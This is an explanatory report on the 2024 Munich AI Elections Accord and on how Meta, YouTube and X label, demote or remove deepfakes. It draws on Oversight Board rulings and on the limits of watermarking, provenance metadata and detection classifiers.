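# Platform policies on synthetic media and the 2024 Munich elections accord

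## What did technology companies promise in Munich in February 2024?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Social media companies write their own rules for such material. In February 2024, twenty technology companies also made a joint voluntary promise to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They made it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of heads of state and security officials. Fake audio had recently circulated before two elections. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording surfaced in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to save their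 vote for November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid an acquaintance $150 to make the New Hampshire fake with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup, and a calling firm then placed 9,581 calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million, though its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on the false caller ID, not the cloned voice itself. The effect of the Slovak fake is less clear. Šimečka lost, and some newspapers wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that reading reductive. They argue that many supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them, so Šimečka's lead was probably never as large as it looked. They also note that more than half the population already believed stories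 about rigged elections. The case does show the problem of bad timing, because the clip spread during a legally imposed silence period, when Slovak media could not discuss election developments.

### The tools, and how each one fails

The companies named a handful of technical tools in the accord, and the platforms' own rules depend on the same ones.

Signed metadata is a record of a file's provenance (its origin and editing history) stored inside the file. The main standard comes from an industry coalition, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. Software that creates or edits a picture records the time, the product used and whether AI was involved. It then cryptographically signs this record along with a short code computed from the picture, so later changes to either the picture or the record can be detected.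 Platforms that read the standard can display the history. LinkedIn, for example, puts a "Cr" icon on such posts, according to the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), in which signatories described their own work.

The signature guards against forgery, but it can be removed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, conceded in *Meeting the moment* (2024), on the day of the launch, that bad actors can strip the information out. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, said this takes seconds. Missing credentials therefore don't show whether a file is genuine or fake, since many genuine photographs have none either.

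A watermark is embedded in the pixels or sound, so it can survive the loss of metadata. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes how the generator adds a faint, consistent pattern while it produces the image. The pattern is invisible to people but readable by a detector built for it. Google's SynthID is the accord's example. Editing can weaken the signal, and a platform needs access to the right detector. Smith's answer was to combine the watermark with signed metadata and a fingerprint of the image in a secure database, so that a copy stripped of its metadata could still be traced to its record.

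None of this helps when a generator doesn't mark its output. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) reports that only 19 of 50 AI image systems tested put any machine-readable marking in their output. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard, and eight used invisible watermarks. Nine put a visible mark on the image. More than a year later, *AI Watermarking* (2026) still described the practice as "limited but growing" and mostly confined to images.

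For unmarked files, a platform can fall back on a classifier, a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Classifiers do well on laboratory data and much worse on what people actually post. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media during 2024, the best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time and three open-source models between 61% and 69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned an older open method to reach 81%, so the gap between free and paid tools may be smaller than it looked. The larger problem is that no commercial system reached 90% on that collection, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). *VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that the measured figures were well below the vendors' marketing claims.

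An accuracy of 82% is not enough for automatic enforcement. Suppose one post in a hundred is fake, and a detector is right 82% of the time on both fake and genuine posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it catches 82 of the 100 fakes but also flags 1,782 genuine posts, so about 22 of every 23 flags are wrong. A platform can require a higher score before it acts, but it will then miss more fakes.

The remaining two tools rely on people. With self-disclosure, uploaders state that a post contains realistic altered or AI-generated media, which works for honest creators but not for people who intend to deceive. User reports catch some of what the other tools miss, but only after people have seen the fake. Microsoft opened a web page at the launch where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. Even a prompt report may come too late when a fake appears two days before a vote, as in Slovakia.

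Once a company has found a fake, it has three main options: add a label to the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or remove it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used all three in 2024. It removed posts that broke its content rules, whether or not they were made with AI, demoted posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false or altered, and added an "AI info" label based on metadata or self-disclosure. An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether it is misleading, since AI-made pictures can be harmless and ordinary editing can produce misleading ones.

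### What the text commits the companies to

The companies published their pact as the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Its target is "Deceptive AI Election Content", which means convincing AI-generated audio, video or images of two kinds. One kind deceptively fakes or alters "the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election. The other gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The signatories set themselves seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, "responsive protection" (quick and proportionate reactions to incidents), evaluation, public awareness and resilience. In pursuit of these they made eight commitments:

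1. To develop technology against the risks. This covers support for tools such as classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata, continued investment in provenance, and "working toward" machine-readable marks on realistic content that users generate.
2. To assess the AI models within the accord's scope, so as to understand how people could abuse them and to improve the controls.
3. To seek to detect Deceptive AI Election Content on their own distribution platforms, where it is meant for the public and viewers could mistake it for real. The options listed include detection software, reading other companies' markers, self-disclosure and user reports.
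4. To seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, in keeping with free expression and safety. Published policies and contextual information are the examples, and platforms are to take particular care over satire, art, documentary, education and political speech.
5. To build resilience across the industry by sharing best practices and by exploring ways to share tools and technical signals after incidents.
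6. To be transparent with the public about how they handle such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. To keep talking to civil society organizations, academics and other experts.
8. To support public awareness, through education campaigns, features that give users context, or open-source tools for others working on the problem.

These verbs bind the companies to very different degrees. The fifth commitment includes "sharing best practices", which a company either did or did not do, and an outsider could in principle find out which. The same commitment then weakens to "exploring pathways" for sharing tools. Where the companies promised only "seeking to" detect and "working toward" marking, a company that tried and failed has kept its word. "Seeking is one thing, doing is another," Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Governing, a magazine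 on state and local government. The measures under the third and fourth commitments follow "might include" and "may include", so each of them is optional.

The third and fourth commitments also weaken each other, because a company has to address only the content that it detects and so has less to do if it detects less. The companies agreed to manage all these risks "in line with their own policies and practices", which leaves each company's existing rules as the standard for its conduct.

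The eight commitments do not contain the words "remove" or "label". The nearest phrase is "working to provide contextual information". *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), the Associated Press's launch report, correctly stated that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center overstated the accord when it credited the signatories with a commitment to remove deceptive content when needed. Some companies went further individually. Smith promised that Microsoft would act quickly to remove such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network, with an appeals process for mistakes.

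The accord's scope is also narrow. The commitments run only "through 2024". They exclude models meant for research or primarily for sale to other businesses, as well as AI-written text, although chatbots can also misinform people about voting. The companies acknowledged that cheapfakes, meaning misleading clips made with ordinary cutting, slowing or looping, can serve the same purposes as AI-generated fakes, but they promised nothing about them. They set no metric for success and no schedule for reports, and they appointed no auditor.

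The accord would only partly have covered the two fakes that preceded it. The Biden call went out over the telephone network, where the promises about online platforms do not apply, so only the commitments for companies that generate synthetic media, such as ElevenLabs, could have applied to it. The Slovak recording spread on social media, but apparently also on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging service that never signed the accord.

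### Who signed and who did not

The AI Elections Accord's launch press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists 20 companies. Some make generators or the models behind them: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X run platforms where fakes spread, and Google and Meta do both. The rest were the chip designer Arm, the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, the image-authentication company Truepic, and Nota. X was a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams after buying it. Seven more companies joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. The Munich Security Conference's page on the accord now names 27 signatories.

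The count of 27 signatories somewhat overstates the accord's coverage. LinkedIn and GitHub both belong to Microsoft. Anthropic and Inflection AI built chatbots, but the accord's definition excludes written answers. According to the press release, the commitments apply only "where they are relevant" to a company's services, so few can apply to a chip designer.

The most conspicuous absentee was Midjourney, which makes one of the most popular image generators. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment at the launch, and it is not among the 27 signatories. Two years later, the US senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies about manipulated media ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed 17 recipients, eight of which had never signed the accord: the generator and model makers Midjourney, xAI, Synthesia,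 Canva and Cohere, and the platforms Bluesky, Pinterest and Reddit. In the letters, Warner (2026) still counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against such threats, more than fourteen months after its commitments had expired.

### First reactions

The companies defended the loose wording as necessary to get everyone to sign. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody was trying to impose a "straitjacket". He also argued for acting together because AI content moves quickly from one platform to the next, so each company's defenses are only as good as the collective effort (Bond, 2024, *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, for the US broadcaster NPR). Smith wrote that no one had elected any technology executive and that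 protecting elections was in the end a task for governments and the law. At the launch, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, welcomed the voluntary steps but said that the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law (Munich Security Conference, 2024, *The launch of the AI Elections Accord*).

Critics doubted that the pact added much. Bond found that it largely described work already underway, and the Brennan Center pointed out that half of the companies had made much the same promises to the Biden administration the summer before, with little reporting since. Free Press, a US media advocacy group, criticized the companies' record. Its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped in the year to November 2023, when they also laid off more than 40,000 people, many of them in content moderation and user safety.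 The group's counsel, Nora Benavidez, wanted human reviewers who knew the local language well, since "you can't simply tech around this problem", and the evidence about classifiers lends her some support.

The sentence that defines the accord's scope includes "open foundational models," so Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center was not quite right when he told Governing that the accord does not mention unsecured open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards. His underlying worry still holds, because a company can assess an open model before release and build a watermark into it, but it cannot see what people do with their copies or stop them from switching the watermark off. There is some sign of this in the study of 50 image systems, where researchers could not detect the model maker's watermark in many services built on models from Stability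 AI, a signatory, or from Black Forest Labs. In its own written critique, the Brennan Center argues more carefully that the promises "ring hollow" from Stability AI and Meta because both give such models away.

The best case for the accord came from outside the industry, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Its *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) grants that the commitments were vague and unenforceable, and calls such criticisms "valid, but also beside the point". It argues that nobody had a complete solution to make mandatory, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. A voluntary pact could at least get competitors to cooperate at once.

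That argument is persuasive for detection and watermarking, where the technology was not ready, but much less so for reporting. Norden asked for progress reports at least every quarter, and the Brennan Center later asked for monthly ones, covering staff numbers, money spent, results of risk assessments and the amount of AI content removed. Publishing those figures required no new technology, and Bruegel itself thought that even the least prepared signatories could manage transparency. The companies left themselves free to decide the frequency and content of any reports, and when the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded them a year later, it had only their own accounts to use.

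## What are Meta's rules, and why does its Oversight Board call them inadequate?

When Meta signed the accord, its rule on manipulated media dated from 2020. Under that rule, the company removed a video only if it had been made or altered with AI and showed people saying words they had not said. The rule did not cover fake audio like the Slovak recording, or any cheapfakes. On February 5, 2024, less than two weeks before the signing, Meta's Oversight Board urged the company to rewrite the rule. Meta set up the Board in 2020 to rule on disputed posts. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to answer policy recommendations publicly within 60 days.

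### The looped Biden video

The February 2024 case concerned a seven-second clip that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. The original footage was from October 2022, when President Biden voted alongside his adult granddaughter. He placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. The post added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported it as hate speech. Meta closed the report automatically, and on appeal a human reviewer left the post up.

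The Oversight Board explained that the clip did not violate Meta's rule because it was not made with AI and it showed Biden doing something he had not done, rather than saying something he had not said. The loop was also so obvious that it was unlikely to fool an average viewer. The caption did not break any rule either. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), Meta's harassment policy permits criminal allegations and expressions of contempt against adult public figures because they can be part of political debate.

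The Board therefore upheld Meta's decision, but it called the policy "incoherent" because it depended on how someone had made a video and not on the harm the video could do. Most phones can edit footage, and the experts whom the Board consulted broadly agreed that ordinary edits are common and not necessarily any less misleading than AI. The Board made three recommendations:

- Extend the policy to audio, to invented actions as well as invented words, and to alterations made by any method.
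- Define the harms it is meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote.
- Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and attach a label to the media itself and to every identical copy.

The third recommendation would make the policy both broader and milder. The Oversight Board thought that in most cases a label could prevent the harm while restricting free speech less than removal would. It also expected labels to be easier to apply in large numbers than fact-checks, whose coverage varies by language and market.

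### Three labels since 2024

Meta accepted much of this in April 2024. It announced that it would label AI-generated images, audio and video as "Made with AI" and stop removing media solely because it had been manipulated. It would still remove posts that broke another rule, such as the ban on hate speech. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on genuine pictures after light retouching, because their editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata. In July 2024 Meta renamed the label "AI Info", conceding that it had not always matched what people expected.

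AI Info is the mildest of Meta's three labels. Meta has never fully described them to its users, and the only detailed public account is in the Oversight Board's rulings, especially its decision on an AI-generated video of the Israel-Iran conflict (2026).

| Label | What triggers it | How it gets onto a post |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Standard AI metadata in a still image, or self-disclosure by the uploader | Automatically, or by a decision of Meta's policy staff |
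| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public on an important matter | Only by a decision of policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same conditions, and reliable signs that AI was used | Only by a decision of policy staff |

Automatic labeling reached only still images because it relies on metadata that image generators embed. Meta said in early 2024 that makers of audio and video generators had not yet begun to add such markers on the same scale. For realistic video and audio, Meta instead requires uploaders to disclose the use of AI or other digital alteration. It told the Board that it penalizes only repeated failures to disclose, and only when a case reaches its own staff. The penalties may limit how widely a user's posts are distributed or temporarily suspend some account features, but Meta does not publish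 the criteria.

The two High Risk labels require more judgment because Meta's policy staff must decide whether a topic matters to the public and whether the evidence of manipulation is good enough. They may rely on news reports or on fact-checkers who can give a technical basis for their findings, such as a detection model's result or a forensic expert's opinion. Ordinary moderators and automated systems cannot apply these labels, so a post must first be escalated to the policy team, which the Board found seldom happens.

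None of the labels directly reduces a post's reach, though people who try to reshare a labeled post may see a pop-up that might discourage some of them. Meta demotes posts through its separate fact-checking program, but in January 2025 it announced that it was ending that program in the United States and moving to Community Notes, which users write. A fact-checker's rating can therefore no longer reduce the reach of an American fake that breaks no other rule.

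### Iraqi Kurdistan, the Philippines and Haifa

Three cases from 2024 and 2025 tested the new system. The first resembled the Slovak affair. Two weeks before the October 2024 elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a post shared audio of an alleged call about rigging the vote, and it drew more than 200,000 views. Some users reported the clip as manipulated, but Meta declined to label it as AI-generated, citing an internal "classifier score" (The National, 2025). The Board found that Meta had not made its manipulated-media label available in Sorani Kurdish, the language of many of the voters.

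The second case involved a protest video paired with chants in support of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, after his transfer to the International Criminal Court in March 2025. About 100,000 people saw it. Meta's systems flagged the post and lowered its visibility outside the United States, but fact-checkers had too many posts to review and never got to it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. Philippine fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false. The Board agreed that the post could stay up, but in *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* it concluded that Meta should have labeled the video and asked the company to explain its labels publicly.

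The most instructive failure came during the war between Israel and Iran. On June 15, 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, labeled in overlaid text as live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The page presented itself as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) identified a very similar TikTok video as false and AI-generated. The Facebook post drew more than 700,000 views.

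Every route to a label or a demotion failed. Meta could not label the post automatically because it was a video, and a page posing as a news outlet was unlikely to disclose that its footage was fake. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not put it forward for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to the fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they did not review it, because Meta flags more posts than they can check. AFP's rating of the similar video could have brought a "false" label and a demotion, but Meta applies such ratings only to identical and near-identical posts, and the added text may have made this one look too different to match. Nobody escalated the post, so the policy staff never considered a High Risk AI label.

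Meta examined the video only after the Board took up the case on November 18, five months after the post, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). It decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. It also saw no ground for removal, since none of its "Trusted Partners", the outside organizations that warn it about dangerous content, had flagged the video. The Board agreed that the video was unlikely to cause imminent physical harm, but it objected that Meta had not assessed the risk itself. Trusted Partners had been telling the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive to their warnings. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for violations that included misrepresented identity and engagement abuse. That removed the page, which had been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

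Meta did not need better detection technology to apply the High Risk AI label, though such technology might have produced an AI Info label. Several commenters had noticed that the video was AI-generated, unrealistic white birds flew through the picture, and Meta's own classifier had flagged the post as possible misinformation. But Meta lacked a way to get that evidence to someone who could act on it, even though it had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, a step that is supposed to free up extra resources.

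### Meta's reply of May 2026

The Board overturned Meta's decision on March 10, 2026, and made seven recommendations. Meta replied on May 8. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reviewed Meta's answers in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

Meta refused one recommendation outright, which was to create a separate Community Standard (its name for a set of published content rules) for AI-generated content. The Board wanted the rules on provenance, labeling and self-disclosure in one place, apart from the rules on misinformation, because much AI content deceives nobody. Mansour called the refusal a missed opportunity for clarity. The recommendation fits awkwardly with the Biden decision, in which the Board argued that deepfakes and cheapfakes deserve the same treatment. The two positions are compatible if the separate standard only covers telling people how a picture was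 made and the rules against deception apply to every technique, but Meta would have to separate the two carefully.

Meta said it already met another recommendation, to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners. It pointed to lists of harmful claims that it prepares with experts before critical events. Mansour replied that such lists help only with crises the company can predict.

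Meta said three more recommendations were partly in place: stronger detection tools, visible Content Credentials, and provenance data and invisible watermarks on everything its own AI tools produce. The incomplete work on the last is hard to excuse because Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA. The Board cited a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's own generators carried Content Credentials and received proper labels.

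Meta was still assessing the feasibility of the remaining two recommendations. One was to publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use. The other was to apply the High Risk labels far more often, with clearer channels from automated systems and ordinary reviewers to the policy team. The delay matters because the second would have helped most in the Haifa case. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had spent more than two years under assessment. By the Board's count, Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations since 2021, but that figure includes those Meta carried out only in part.

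### The rulings of September 2026

On September 17, 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove two more AI-generated videos and called the company's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

The first video showed a Labour Party councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. A Facebook user posted it in November 2025 in an album that also contained a photograph of the councillor at a protest against the far right. The album drew just over 5,000 views. She and another person reported the video and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board intervened.

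Meta then defended its inaction on several grounds. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company did not consider the words hate speech because it read them as a claim about some refugees, not all. It does not protect adult public figures from "unwanted manipulated imagery". It also thought the video was probably meant as comedy and so unlikely to deceive the public. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), a news blog's account of the ruling, adds that Meta saw no need for a High Risk label because no election or crisis was near and few people had engaged with the post. Meta did not penalize the uploader for hiding the use of AI.

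The Oversight Board split twice over this video, according to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). A majority found the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes and ordered it removed as hate speech. A minority thought that it targeted the councillor's supposed views and that political speech should face a higher bar for removal.

If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority saw it as familiar political satire and thought an AI Info label was enough. Another would have removed it, partly because the harm was so serious and partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. The Board therefore ordered the video removed for hate speech, and most members still did not consider deception alone a sufficient reason for removal.

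The second video was a fake made from a news interview with a young Muslim woman, who had spoken as a volunteer for a campaign on women's health education. It mocked her by presenting her as a newly appointed health official who exercised and gave dietary advice while eating junk food, and commenters ridiculed her weight and hijab. A user reported the post, but again no human reviewed it, and it carried no AI label.

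According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, Meta said its ban on unwanted manipulated imagery did not apply because the woman had not reported the post herself and because the ban covers changes to a person's face or body, not invented actions. The 2020 rule had the same gap, which had allowed the Biden clip. The Board found that the video broke Meta's rules on bullying and harassment, and it asked the company to extend the ban to fakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did.

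The Board had also ruled on sexualized fakes in earlier cases. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), it found that two explicit images resembling public figures from India and the United States had to be removed. It later overturned Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram video that impersonated a woman, in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*.

The Board made nine recommendations across the two September cases. It wants Meta to demote posts with High Risk labels and put a click-through warning screen in front of AI-generated content, according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian. It also wants Meta to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (2026). Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to carry out the ruling within seven days and answer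 the recommendations later. That answer was due in mid-November 2026, but there seems to have been no news coverage of one.

### Should deceptive fakes lose reach?

The Board judges Meta by a test from international human rights law, which the company has said it will respect. A restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights or safety, and be the least intrusive measure that works. In the Board's view, protecting people from deception does not by itself justify a restriction. Otherwise a company could suppress any claim it considered false. A label passes the test easily because the post stays up and viewers learn more about it.

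In the Haifa case in March 2026, some Board members argued that labels alone are too weak in wartime. They said deceptive footage can do serious damage without causing imminent violence, because it makes it harder for people to find credible information and hold governments to account. They wanted Meta to demote posts with High Risk AI labels or stop recommending them. By September, the Board's recommendations included demotion.

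Meta would find it hard to reject demotion on principle, because outside the United States it already demotes posts that fact-checkers rate false. The Board acknowledged that Meta would also have demoted the Haifa video if fact-checkers had rated it false. Demoting posts after they receive a High Risk label would still give Meta more power, because its own staff would make the decision instead of independent fact-checkers.

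Meta's best argument is that neither metadata nor classifiers are reliable, and in wartime a false alarm could discredit genuine evidence. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video to be probably AI-generated, although the strike had happened. A hasty label on authentic footage of such an event would help anyone who wanted to deny that it happened. This is a good reason to have people decide when to apply the High Risk labels, but it does not explain why reported posts with hundreds of thousands of views never reached those people.

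The free-expression argument is weaker when it is used to defend leaving fakes unlabeled. Meta again relied on comic intent in its *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician*. In a comment on that case, EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, argued that a fake should be labeled if there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead many people, even if it is satire or no election is near. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and a "High Risk" warning on an obvious joke would be heavy-handed. But even the Board members who saw the councillor video as satire wanted an AI Info label on it.

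## What do YouTube and X require, and do AI labels appear in practice?

Meta's High Risk labels depend on policy staff who seldom see the posts that need them. YouTube, which Google owns, relies first on uploaders instead. In November 2023 it announced that they would have to disclose realistic synthetic media, and EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels research group, expected the rule to take effect in 2024. X has no general disclosure rule. Its written policy bans misleading media altogether, but the company leaves much of the detection to users.

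### YouTube's disclosure rule

YouTube built the duty into its upload process in March 2024. In YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, the launch announcement, the company defined realistic content as anything a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. Uploaders have to disclose such content in three cases:

- It makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not say or do.
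- It alters footage of a real event or place.
- It shows a realistic scene that never happened.

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic footage of a tornado moving toward a real city, for example, but not a unicorn ride through a fantasy world. YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, also exempts minor edits such as beauty filters, color adjustment and background blur, as well as AI help with scripts and captions. Creators may also clone their own voices for dubbing without disclosing it, but they must disclose a clip that makes someone else appear to give advice they never gave.

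YouTube has since added a fourth case to the rule, AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video, and began labeling such music in October 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*. The rule has also become narrower in one respect. The 2024 announcement covered "altered or synthetic media, including generative AI", which could include ordinary editing, but the current help page covers only AI. The looped Biden clip would therefore need no disclosure today, although YouTube's general content rules apply to every video.

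For two years, most viewers were unlikely to notice YouTube's AI labels. YouTube put them in the expanded description, which viewers have to open, and added one to the video itself only for sensitive topics such as elections, health, news and finance. In May 2026 it moved the label for all realistic AI content to directly below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts, its short vertical videos. Labels for animated or slightly altered content stayed in the description.

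YouTube now also adds a label itself if a creator does not answer the question about AI and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) reports that the company did not specify its detection methods.

A creator who disagrees with an automatic label can usually remove it by changing the answer to "No" in YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing uploads. Labels are permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, videos with C2PA metadata, and videos that staff have reviewed and labeled. In its May announcement, YouTube limited the C2PA rule to metadata showing that a video was fully AI-generated, but its help page omits that condition. The narrower version makes more sense because metadata also records light retouching,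 which is why Meta's first AI label angered photographers.

The easy appeal protects honest creators from classifier errors, which could be numerous on a site of YouTube's size, but it also lets dishonest uploaders remove labels based only on a classifier. The permanent labels rest on firmer evidence, though YouTube still depends on human reviewers to catch AI files that were never marked or had their markings removed.

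YouTube may penalize creators who "consistently choose not to disclose" by having staff label their content, removing it, or suspending them from the YouTube Partner Program, which pays them a share of advertising revenue. PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see* (2026) says formal enforcement of the disclosure duty began in May 2025 and interprets the quoted phrase to mean a pattern rather than a single omission. If so, the penalties would do little to deter someone who opens a new account to post one fake two days before an election.

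YouTube promises that disclosure does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. But PPC Land points out that the recommendation system responds to what people watch and skip, so a label could still reduce a video's reach by putting viewers off.

### X's rule from 2020 to the present

Twitter, now X, announced its first rule on manipulated media in February 2020. Its staff were to judge whether the media were significantly altered or fabricated, were shared deceptively, and were likely to cause serious harm. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), Twitter would remove posts that met all three conditions and might label or remove deceptive ones that seemed unlikely to do harm. Roth and Achuthan (2020), who announced the rule for the company, wrote that Twitter would also make most labeled tweets less visible and warn people before they shared them.

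Wagner (2020) reported in *Twitter will label, remove ‘deepfake’ videos under new policy* that Twitter's rule covered ordinary editing as well as deepfakes. Twitter thus had a rule against cheapfakes four years before the Oversight Board urged Meta to adopt one.

By April 2023, under Musk, the company had a broader policy that also covered unaltered footage given a false context, such as an old clip presented as new (*Synthetic and manipulated media policy*, 2023). The policy applied only if the media, altered or not, was likely to cause serious harm, affect public safety or create widespread confusion on public issues. X reserved removal for the more dangerous posts and said it might label others. It exempted memes and satire unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media", and it also allowed cartoons, commentary and posts that correct falsehoods.

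The current rule is part of X's *Authenticity* (2025), dated April 2025. Users may not share "inauthentic media, including, manipulated, or out-of-context media" if it may cause "widespread confusion on public issues", a threat to public safety or serious harm. The ban covers altered media when users share them "as authentic" and the alteration "fundamentally changes" their meaning. X lists one exception: "Sharing manipulated or out-of-context media in non-deceptive ways." It also says it may not act when it cannot reliably tell whether media are misleading.

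X told the state in its *California Terms of Service Report* that it had merged its older policies into this page "without removing or changing any current policy language", but the 2023 and 2025 texts differ. X no longer lists memes or satire as exceptions for media, though it still allows parody accounts that identify themselves as such. The policy now covers media that "can" cause confusion, whereas the earlier text covered only media "likely" to do so. The list of penalties includes reduced reach, deletion of posts and suspension of accounts, but no longer includes the labels described in 2023. X may have made some of these changes before the merger, but satirists now have a vaguer text to rely on.

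The page does not mention Community Notes either. X displays these user-written corrections under a post when enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate them helpful. Contributors can use a note to point out that a video is fake, but the note does not mean that X has found a violation.

### The cloned voice of Kamala Harris

In July 2024 Musk reposted a mock campaign advertisement that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris, then running for president, call herself the "ultimate diversity hire". The video's maker had described it as a parody, but Musk wrote only that it was amazing, with a laughing emoji, and X left his post up.

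Under X's 2023 policy, which then applied, the video easily counted as altered, because the policy's list of relevant factors included both overdubbed audio and the use of AI to simulate a real person. Although the video concerned a presidential election, it gave no false information about how to vote and threatened nobody, so harm is harder to show and there was little case for removal.

Whether X should have labeled it depends on the exception for satire. Many viewers would have recognized the joke from the script, in which Harris insulted herself. But the voice sounded like hers, and Musk's post left out the only explicit sign that it was a parody. A label stating that the voice was AI-generated would have cleared up any confusion without spoiling the joke, but X's employees would have had to correct a post by the company's owner.

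Musk would have a somewhat better defense under X's current wording because he never claimed that the recording was authentic. A critic could reply that dropping the word "parody" was itself deceptive, and X's text does not settle the question. YouTube's rule is much easier to apply. An uploader would have to disclose the video because it makes a real person appear to say something she did not say, and YouTube exempts unrealistic content but not satire as such.

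### What X changed in 2026

X's most concrete new penalty is to stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, fake combat footage spread widely on the platform. One AI-generated video showed missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem. Users had attached a Community Note to it, but the account that posted it remained eligible for X's program that pays creators for engagement, according to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026).

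On March 3 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of creator revenue for 90 days. X would permanently remove repeat offenders from the program. It would identify such posts through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools. Under a policy Musk announced in October 2023, a post corrected by a note already earned nothing, but a note on an undisclosed AI war video could now cost the whole account its revenue.

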